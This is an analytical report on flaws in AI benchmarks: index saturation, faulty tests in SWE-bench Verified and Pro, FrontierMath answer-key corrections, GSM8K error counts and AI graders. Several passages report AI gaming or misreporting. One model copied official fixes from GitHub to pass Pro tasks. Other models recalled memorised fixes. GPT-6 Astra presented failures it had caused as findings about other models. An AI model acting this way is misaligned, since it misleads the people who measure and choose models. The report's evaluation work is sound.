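On the flat part of the curve, a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score. Going from 95% to 97% takes more added ability than going from 50% to 60%. But on a 200-question test, the first improvement is only four extra correct answers and the second is twenty, so chance can more easily produce the first. For a score of p on n questions, the uncertainty in estimated ability is 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). It is more than twice as large at a score of 95% as at 50%, and about three and a half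 times as large at 98%. High scores therefore give less precise estimates of ability, even though their small standard errors in points make them look precise.

Mistakes in a test also distort ability estimates most near the top. Suppose 3% of the answer key is wrong, so the real ceiling is 97%. A score of 95% is then about 98% of the achievable maximum. Correcting for the lower ceiling raises the model's estimated ability by as much as an improvement from 50% to 71% would. For a model that scored 50%, the same correction adds only 1.5 percentage points. At exactly 100%, the curve gives no upper limit on ability.

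The index relies on harder tests once the easier ones no longer separate models, which works only while harder tests exist. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 100% on the security test ExploitBench, both of which are among the index's 59 benchmarks.

The leaders are close together on the index as well. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra 169 each, GPT-6.1 Sol 168, and both Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 166. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google had released in early September, scored 157. The top five are within three points of each other, and a single model's rating can shift by that much between publications. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. A rating can change even when the model doesn't, because adding benchmarks or scores changes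 the fit for every model. The order of these two models is more stable than their ratings, since Astra leads Fable 5.1 by three points in the October ratings and by two in Lee's.

Lee also calculates the index for separate subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Much of the difference between the two models cancels out in the overall rating. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them equal scores on its own composite index and on a separate index of coding agents. It also found that Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable on the general index and about 60% as much on the coding one. When quality is that close, price may be a better reason to choose one model over the other.

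### Top of the index, short of the standard at work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first full round, in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The researchers graded the work against the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's.

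Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average, so in that round the two models were as close at work as they were on the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model could take over two thirds of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small an allowance of text, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

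Newer models also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on those two models and four others. None of the six, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. A top ECI ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do this work unaided.

Part of the explanation may be what benchmarks leave out. They tend to consist of tasks that a program can grade, and developers sometimes train models with particular tests in mind. In Epoch AI's October round, models did best at well-defined coding and data analysis, which resemble common benchmark tasks, and worst where they had to use judgement, such as deciding what an experiment had shown. An index built largely from well-defined tasks would barely reflect a model's progress on tasks that require judgement.

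The October round had only 11 tasks, so it could also have missed a real difference between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If the gap between them had a standard deviation of about 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be 7.5 points, and one model would have needed a lead of about 15 points to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The tasks also come from a single organisation, whose staff do more research and chart-making than most office workers.

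A larger test from November covers a wider range of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, produced the tasks with help from 14 specialist companies. Kan and colleagues describe Fable 5.2 as "smart but expensive". GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite poor results in software engineering, so a company that mainly needs programming could choose badly by following the overall ranking. It would learn more from trying the leading models on a few dozen of its own tasks.

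## Coding tests: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

After its release in August 2024, SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding score in announcements of new models. OpenAI, which had created it from an older benchmark, abandoned it in February 2026 and its suggested replacement, SWE-bench Pro, in July. Several other groups have since checked the same tasks, so the faults in these two benchmarks are unusually well documented.

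### From a bug report to a graded task

People who find a fault in open-source software usually report it by opening an "issue" on GitHub, a website that hosts code. A programmer then submits a fix as a pull request, a set of changes that often includes new tests. The original SWE-bench (2023) uses issues and pull requests from 12 Python projects. The evaluator restores a project's code to its state just before a fix, gives the model that code and the text of the issue, and hides everything that came later.

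Two groups of hidden tests check the model's patch. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Those in the second group, the regression tests, pass both before and after the original fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken something else. The model solves the task only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

The programmers who wrote these tests already knew what the fix looked like. They wanted to confirm that their own change worked and had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI tried to remove this weakness in 2024. Software developers, 93 of them according to *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each one for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified.

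### What OpenAI found in February

For its second review, OpenAI ran its reasoning model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that were too strict about how the model wrote its fix. In the task pylint-4551, a user reports that a tool for drawing diagrams of a program ignores Python's type hints, the notes that state what kind of data a variable holds, and asks for the diagram to show "a : String". The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name. The issue never mentions the name. A model that corrects the diagram without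 creating a function with that name still fails, because the failed import stops the test file from running.

Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. For example, the task sympy-18199 concerns a function in an algebra library that finds whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The original pull request fixed that bug and two others, and the hidden tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only the first. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

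### Where the ceiling is

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If models can't pass those 82 by ability alone and the other 418 are sound, the ceiling is

418 / 500 = 83.6%

The best score at the time, 80.9%, was therefore already about 97% of the achievable maximum.

Stanford's AI Index puts performance on SWE-bench Verified close to 100% of a human baseline. That doesn't mean models solved nearly all 500 tasks, so the figure doesn't necessarily contradict this calculation.

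The 84% is also less firm than it appears, because OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can sometimes guess an unstated detail, though how often depends on the detail. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and rate how far the tests went beyond the description. A task counted as over-strict only if both judges objected. On tasks whose status was already known, the pair caught 100 of 112 over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 fair ones.

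The judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 23%. In 78 of them, the tests accept only one of several reasonable results, such as a particular error message. In the other 39, the tests depend on how the programmer wrote the fix, as in the pylint task. Counting only those 39 as unsolvable gives a maximum score of 92%, and counting all 117 gives 77%. OpenAI's count gives a maximum between the two. The 30 best submissions on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest, so over-strict tests make a task much harder but not impossible.

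Aggarwal and Hu then estimated how many of the failures were undeserved. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed the issue-specific tests of flagged tasks but passed the regression tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the test requirements that the task description didn't specify, then retested the patches, and 61% passed. Counting those as solved would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the top 30 submissions and change the rank of 28 of them, some by as many as ten places.

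These gains are upper limits, because a looser test can also let a wrong patch through. When the researchers applied the same procedure to tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Still, most of the order on this leaderboard might change, whereas FrontierMath's ranking barely moved after its correction. Submissions near the top tend to have similar scores, so a few tasks can move a submission several places.

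### Models that remember the fix

A model can also pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later Django version.

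SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which means it solved 400 of the 500 tasks. If the 31 tasks were among those, counting them as unsolved would lower the score to about 74%. Memory of those tasks could have added at most that six-point difference, since the model may have guessed some of the details. The benchmark is supposed to show whether a model can fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet, and remembering `edit_only` doesn't help with that, even though an experienced Django developer might have remembered it too and would count that as knowing the job.

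To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task. GPT-5 was given the answers and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task's text, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. When given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

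The interviewer knew the answers and could have revealed them by accident, so a second AI judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. There is strong evidence that these models saw some of the material in training, but it is much less clear how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many tasks were contaminated or estimate the points gained.

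Aggarwal and Hu suggest a more direct check. Researchers could ask a model to supply a task's unstated details, first from the issue alone and then with the project's code, and compare the results for models released at different times. A model that gives the name `get_annotation` before seeing any code has probably memorised it.

CodingFleet's *AI coding progress tracker* lists a best result of 93.9% by June 2026, and gentic.news' *Claude Fable 5* reports 95.0% for that model. Both pages are secondary trackers and not especially authoritative. If the 95% figure is right, though, the model solved 475 tasks, including at least 57 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty. Better guesses about a project's conventions could explain some of those successes, as could memorized solutions, but the total score doesn't show how much each contributed.

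### The replacement

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, seemed to avoid the problems with SWE-bench Verified. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the fixes often require changes to several files. Each task has a longer specification than a typical GitHub issue, including a list of requirements and the interfaces the tests use.

The extra text fills some of the gaps that made Verified unfair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that it also changes the task. The model works from a curated specification instead of having to work out what a user meant. The benchmark's makers acknowledged from the start that their tests could still reject valid solutions.

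In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on Pro and 80% on Verified, so the new benchmark appeared to leave plenty of room for progress. OpenAI's contamination check found fewer and milder cases on Pro than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also switched its public dashboard to Pro and tested all models with the same setup, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

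The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI issued its retraction afterward, on 8 July 2026.

OpenAI's audit began with an automated filter that checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks inside the projects' code, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five engineers judged each suspicious task before looking at the filter's explanation, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so both may have missed some faults.

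### Broken in both directions

OpenAI's overall estimate that 30% of Pro tasks are broken does not mean that the highest honest score is 70%, because some of the faults make tasks easier to pass. Weak tests check only part of the requested feature, so they let incomplete work pass. The other faults, which are over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, cause correct work to fail.

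OpenAI's engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the agents did so in 4.1% (about 30). Excluding those tasks leaves 170 to 180 whose tests might reject a correct solution. The ceiling would then be roughly 75% to 77%, still below the top score of 80.3%. This estimate is rough because the engineers often found several faults in one task.

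An outside auditor had warned about weak tests in SWE-bench Pro in February, the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Using Anthropic's Claude as an assistant, the auditor had checked 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks and concluded that the benchmark was much worse than Verified. The most common problem was that tests were too lenient. One task is to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so the new feature is never tested. The auditor also found a test that requires a wrong answer. It checks an operator meaning "is not one of" and passes only if the operator returns "false" for 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, even though 3 is not in the list.

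The auditor and OpenAI disagree about which fault is more common, which may be because they chose tasks differently. The auditor's random sample included tasks that models pass. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are much more useful for finding unfair tests than tests that are too easy. Its Verified audit had the same limitation because it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

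Yao and colleagues instead examined patches that had passed. For each one, an AI agent wrote new tests based on the task's stated requirements and kept only those that the official solution passed. If the patch failed a new test, a second agent decided whether the task really included the requirement being tested. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on each benchmark, and this process rejected 7.6% of its passing patches on Verified and 29.2% on Pro. Its score fell from 80.5% to 74.4% on Verified and from 51.4% to 36.4% on Pro.

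Those lower scores aren't fully corrected, because the method never restores credit for good patches that the original tests rejected. On Verified, Yao and colleagues would subtract about 6 points, while Aggarwal and Hu would add as many as 12 to the leading submissions. These adjustments can't be combined because the two studies used different models, but they suggest that Verified's tests mainly err by rejecting good patches, while Pro's often reject good patches and often accept bad ones. It is also hard to tell whether a patch is incomplete or the task is unclear. When Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of their audit on three other benchmarks, the full audit confirmed only about half of the cheaper version's rejections. They attributed the disagreement mainly to vague instructions.

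Models with internet access could also pass Pro by looking up the fixes, which are public, instead of solving the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model had copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of almost 16 points on the 731-task test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed Pro from its rankings because some models had found the answers in the record of past changes that came with the project's code.

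### Can a competitor judge the test?

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. The 80.3% score belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, nearly 22 points behind. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* noted that the retraction came in the same week as the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even a company that audits honestly can choose which benchmarks to audit and when.

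The objection is a good reason to look for other evidence, and there is now quite a lot. The most useful comes from Scale AI, which built the benchmark and had an incentive to defend it. In October, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI published a repaired version in which they had fixed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures count different things. About half of the 480 tasks had defects in the grading software or the computing environment, 212 (29% of the benchmark) had faults in the instructions or the tests, and the other 21 fitted no category.

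Academic researchers got similar figures. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 258 Pro tasks for over-strict tests alone. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a study of how well AI models write software tests, kept only 461 of Pro's 731 tasks after a quality check, because the models' tests had to be compared with reliable official ones.

| Check | What it counted | Pro tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 200 | 27% |
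| Dan and colleagues | Faults in instructions or tests | 212 | 29% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken tasks | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Over-strict tests only | 258 | 35% |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Tests below a quality threshold | 270 | 37% |

The definitions differ, so the close agreement is partly luck. Aggarwal and Hu could not measure false alarms on Pro because they had no set of tasks known to be fair, and *SWEPatchTest* uses a stricter threshold than whether a task is usable. Even so, it is hard to argue that OpenAI invented the problem. OpenAI had also criticised its own benchmark, Verified, five months earlier, when its latest model was within a point of the top score.

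OpenAI's models still scored below Anthropic's after the repairs. On Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, compared with 96.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 95.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran in Anthropic's harness and the GPT models in OpenAI's, so the scores again reflect the model and harness together.

### After the repairs

Scale AI's engineers required each task's instructions to mention every behaviour the hidden tests check, without explaining how the official fix achieves it. They left the existing tests unchanged and discarded tasks whose tests were faulty. Whenever they changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the old version nor the solution wrote a fix from the new text. They kept the change only if that fix passed.

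One task asks for a scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the models' code used the folder name, "Sample.app", which was a fair reading of the instructions. The hidden test expected "Sample". No model solved the task until the instructions said to drop ".app", and then all five systems the team compared did.

Opus 5 failed four of the 642 remaining tasks. Much of Pro's apparent difficulty therefore came from flaws in the benchmark. Some of the improvement may have other causes, because clearer instructions make a task easier and the public fixes predate the models, which may have learned them in training. Blocking internet access during the test doesn't prevent that.

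The repaired benchmark is also saturated. It still separates weaker systems, with the lowest of the 11 tested scoring 87.2%, but it does little to help a buyer choose among the leaders. Dan and colleagues therefore offer a harder subset of 51 tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. They selected these tasks partly because models had failed them, and say that even this subset can't separate the top four systems. At a score of 90%, the standard error on 51 tasks is about 4 points.

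### The coding tests that developers report now

By September 2026, OpenAI's launch table no longer included SWE-bench. The company reported GPT-6 Astra's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, its internal database migration tasks and a composite index from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's recent results also include Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode.

DeepSWE seems to be what OpenAI had asked for. Engineers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, along with tests designed to check what the software does. Yet outside checks of it have produced conflicting results. *SWEPatchTest* kept 110 of the 113 tasks after its quality review, but Yao and colleagues examined passing patches from models released before GPT-6 Astra and rejected 43.5% of them, which cut the overall success rate from 45.7% to 25.8%.

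Both findings could be right. The reviewers for *SWEPatchTest* judged the official tests mainly by reading them alongside the task and its solution, whereas Yao and colleagues looked at what models had submitted. Tests can look thorough until someone submits a patch that is wrong in a way the test writers didn't anticipate. Dan and colleagues found something similar with Pro, where a review of failed runs exposed 39 suspect tasks that reading alone had missed. But Yao and colleagues relied on AI agents to decide what a task requires, and a human check of a few hundred of the DeepSWE rejections would do a lot to settle the matter.

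In the launch table, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 72.7% and 74.1% on DeepSWE, a spread of less than two tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the differences are too small to rank the models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, Astra scored 57.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1%. Gemini may be much better at the kind of work in DeepSWE than at running commands in a terminal. Weak tests could also produce the DeepSWE tie by passing careless patches along with careful ones. If the scores are stuck well below DeepSWE's ceiling, the tie reflects stagnation, but nobody knows where that ceiling is.

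None of these audits covered FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0 or OpenAI's unreleased database migration tasks. The composite index at least comes from a company that doesn't build the models, but OpenAI's table gives no index score for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 led the index with 70, three points ahead of Astra.

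## Mathematics tests: FrontierMath and the trouble with answer keys

The coding benchmarks failed largely because their hidden tests rejected good patches or accepted bad ones. A mathematics problem with one correct answer seems to avoid this, because a program can check the model's answer and nobody has to judge whether the work is complete. Epoch AI made this case when it introduced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, adding that mathematics requires long chains of exact reasoning. Leading models at the time scored close to 100% on older tests such as GSM8K but solved less than 2% of FrontierMath.

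However, the program only checks whether a model's answer matches the answer key. If the mathematician who wrote the problem got the answer wrong, the program will mark every correct answer wrong. On very hard problems, few people can spot the error.

### How FrontierMath works

Expert mathematicians wrote original problems for the benchmark, so that models could not find the answers in textbooks or online. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The benchmark now has 338 problems. Epoch AI has published 12 of them and normally reports scores on the other 326.

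The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an exact algebraic expression. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. Only the answer is graded, so a model can earn the point with faulty reasoning. But Epoch AI notes in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) that lucky guesses are rare because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

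Epoch AI also limits models to 1,000,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, counting both what the model reads and what it writes, and the model has to submit an answer at 660,000 tokens. The limit used to be 100,000. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 under the old limit and 29% under the new one. It had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems, so part of the gain may have been luck.

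### Who owns the problems

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for the benchmark, commissioned the first 300 problems, and owns them. OpenAI has the statements of all 300 and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. In Tier 4, which was added later, Epoch AI withholds both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems from OpenAI.

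Withholding only the solutions gives weaker protection, because a developer that has the problem statements could pay mathematicians to solve them or train a model on similar problems. OpenAI agreed not to train on the FrontierMath material, but the agreement was verbal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept to it.

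More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the original benchmark, many without knowing about OpenAI's role. That role became public on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model. The Decoder, citing a LessWrong post, reports that the contributors had signed agreements to keep the problems secret and that most believed only Epoch AI would use their work.

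Epoch AI replied that its contract barred it from publicly naming OpenAI without the company's permission. It conceded that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that its communication with them "should have been more systematic and transparent". It promised to tell future contributors who was paying and who would have access to the problems before they agreed to take part.

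The secrecy also made mistakes harder to find, because outsiders could not audit FrontierMath's private problems without OpenAI's consent.

### From 7% to 42%

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had a serious fault, such as an ambiguous statement, a wrong answer or a bug in the grading script. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

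These estimates were far too low. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were right and promised a thorough human review. It released version 2 on 12 June.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
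| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The early checks may have missed so much because solving one of these problems from scratch can take an expert days, whereas a model can attempt all 350 many times. If its answers to a problem agree with one another but not with the key, a human reviewer knows to check that problem. This method won't reveal a mistake that the model and the problem's author both make.

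The corrections also cast doubt on an earlier estimate of how many problems AI models could not solve. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its FrontierMath runs and found that models had solved 165 (57%) of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once. It estimated that more attempts would raise that share to at most 70%. After allowing for 10% of the problems being faulty, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time.

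If a third of the problems had fatal errors, the maximum score was only about 67%, and those models had already solved roughly 85% of the sound problems. The 85% is a rough figure because some problems may have been flagged by mistake, and a model can sometimes guess what an ambiguous problem was meant to ask. Epoch AI had also picked ten problems that no model had solved and run GPT-5 on each of them another 100 times, and it failed every time. The problems may have been too hard for GPT-5, but a wrong answer key would have produced the same result.

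### Higher scores in much the same order

Models scored higher on version 2 but ranked in a similar order. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose Tier 4 score at high effort rose from roughly 35%, the figure a reader would have seen in May, to about 72.5% on the corrected test.

The corrections may not explain the whole increase. GPT-5.5 solved about 17 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, or 35%. If it had failed all 12 of the problems that Epoch AI corrected, and then solved every one, it would have solved 29 of the 41 private problems now in the tier, or 71%. That is slightly below the reported score, so luck or a change in the test settings probably also helped.

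Simple arithmetic shows how a badly flawed test can still rank models correctly. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the problems can't be solved as written, and that these are no harder or easier than the rest. A model that would score *p* on a sound test then scores

(1 − *f*) × *p*

Broken problems lower every score by the same proportion, so the order stays the same, but the gaps between models shrink and become harder to tell from chance. If a third of the problems are broken, two models that would otherwise score 60% and 48% would score 40% and 32%. On 290 problems, the gap would fall from 2.9 standard errors to 2.0, and a somewhat smaller lead would no longer be statistically significant.

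The old FrontierMath scores were therefore still useful for choosing the better of two models if the gap was large, but much less useful for measuring how much mathematics the models could do. Epoch AI had projected that models would reach 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026, which would hardly have been possible if a third of the problems were flawed.

The corrections also provide modest evidence that OpenAI's models hadn't memorised the old answer key. A model that had memorised it would have reproduced its mistakes and lost those points when Epoch AI corrected them, but all the models' scores went up, including OpenAI's. The evidence is only modest because some corrections may have changed a problem's wording without changing its answer.

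The best score on Tier 4 is now 100%, which Epoch AI measured for GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, less than four months after it released version 2. OpenAI had reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, one problem short of a perfect score. A perfect score suggests that the repaired answer key is sound, unless the model had seen the key or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it. Tiers 1 to 3 are easier but have about seven times as many problems, so a few remaining errors in the answer key could keep the best scores there below 100%.

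### The 42% figure for GSM8K

By coincidence, 42% is also the AI Index's questionable error rate for the school mathematics test GSM8K. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists error rates for nine benchmarks. It takes them from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which measured something else.

Truong and colleagues wanted to find faulty questions without reading them all. They assumed that a benchmark measures a single ability, so models that answer one question correctly should also tend to answer the others correctly. A question that strong models miss and weak models get right is therefore suspicious. The researchers ranked each benchmark's questions by how badly they broke this pattern, and experts examined the 50 most suspicious. Precision@50, the share of those 50 that turned out to be faulty, is a poor guide to how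 many of the other 947 questions in the version of GSM8K the researchers used are faulty.

The AI Index also seems to have mistaken counts for percentages. One question out of 50 is 2%, so every percentage has to be an even number, but the Index's chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. Truong and colleagues' original chart shows the number of faulty questions beside each bar. If experts found that 42 of the 50 GSM8K questions were faulty, the precision was 84%, which is the highest the study reports. The Index cites the 84% alongside its chart, but no bar in the chart goes above 42%.

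Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from the same institute, gives the overall rate as up to one in twenty. The article applies this figure to benchmarks in general, whereas the study cites it only for GSM8K.

The true rate depends on what counts as a fault. An earlier group of researchers had labelled 88 of the 997 questions (9%) invalid because they were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. In one of these questions, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300 for a carnival. The total is $2,180, but the key gives $2,280 because its author used $400 for the last girl. Truong and colleagues' expert found another 16 invalid questions, bringing the total to about 10%.

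The rate is much higher if it includes grading faults. For one question, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The researchers had an OpenAI model review the first 100 questions and then checked its work. They found that about 30 were invalid, 28 of them because of grading faults. Those faults came from one public leaderboard's software, and an evaluator with a better grader would avoid them.

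A few errors can distort the ranking more on a saturated test than many errors can on a hard one. When GSM8K was corrected, DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rose from third from last to second. FrontierMath's order changed much less after its correction, even though a far larger share of its problems were faulty. This is probably because the best models solve nearly all of GSM8K's sound problems, so the faulty ones account for most of the differences between them. On the old FrontierMath, the models still differed widely on the sound problems.

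### When the grader can't recognise a right answer

A correct answer key still isn't enough when the answers are formulas, because the same formula can be written in many ways. Many evaluators therefore have another AI model compare the answer with the key. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems.

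A mathematician first cleaned the data, editing 647 problem statements and labelling 247 problems unsuitable for automatic grading. Some of these required a proof, which a program can't check against a short answer, and 61 had originally included a picture. GPT-5 identified 28 of the 61 as lacking enough information. Omni-Judge, the benchmark's own grading model, marked it wrong on 27 of those 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini marked it wrong on all 28.

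The researchers then gave five leading models the other 4,181 problems, a set they call Omni-MATH-2-Filtered, and had both graders mark the same answers. Switching the grader to GPT-5 mini changed the ranking and moved Google's Gemini 3 Pro into first place. The graders disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where their scores for one model differed by 12 points.

To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where both the problem and its key were sound. In one case, the key gave the answer as a sum of *n* terms, and GPT-5 gave an equal formula, *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it looked different from the key.

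A better grader can also apply a flawed answer key more strictly. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to treat the key as correct and marked the answer wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it right through faulty reasoning. Ballon and colleagues found such dataset faults in 14 of the 100 disagreements, even though they had already cleaned the problem statements.

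FrontierMath largely avoids this difficulty because models submit their answers as code, which a program can compare exactly with an answer key. The key still has to be correct, and the people who write it have to solve the problems first.

### Problems without an answer key

In September 2026, Epoch AI released a benchmark that needs no answer key, because a program checks every step of a model's proof. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

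Earlier benchmarks of unsolved problems asked for an object that a program could test, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open questions in mathematics don't have this form, and those that do each need their own checking program. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from one such benchmark because their checkers didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

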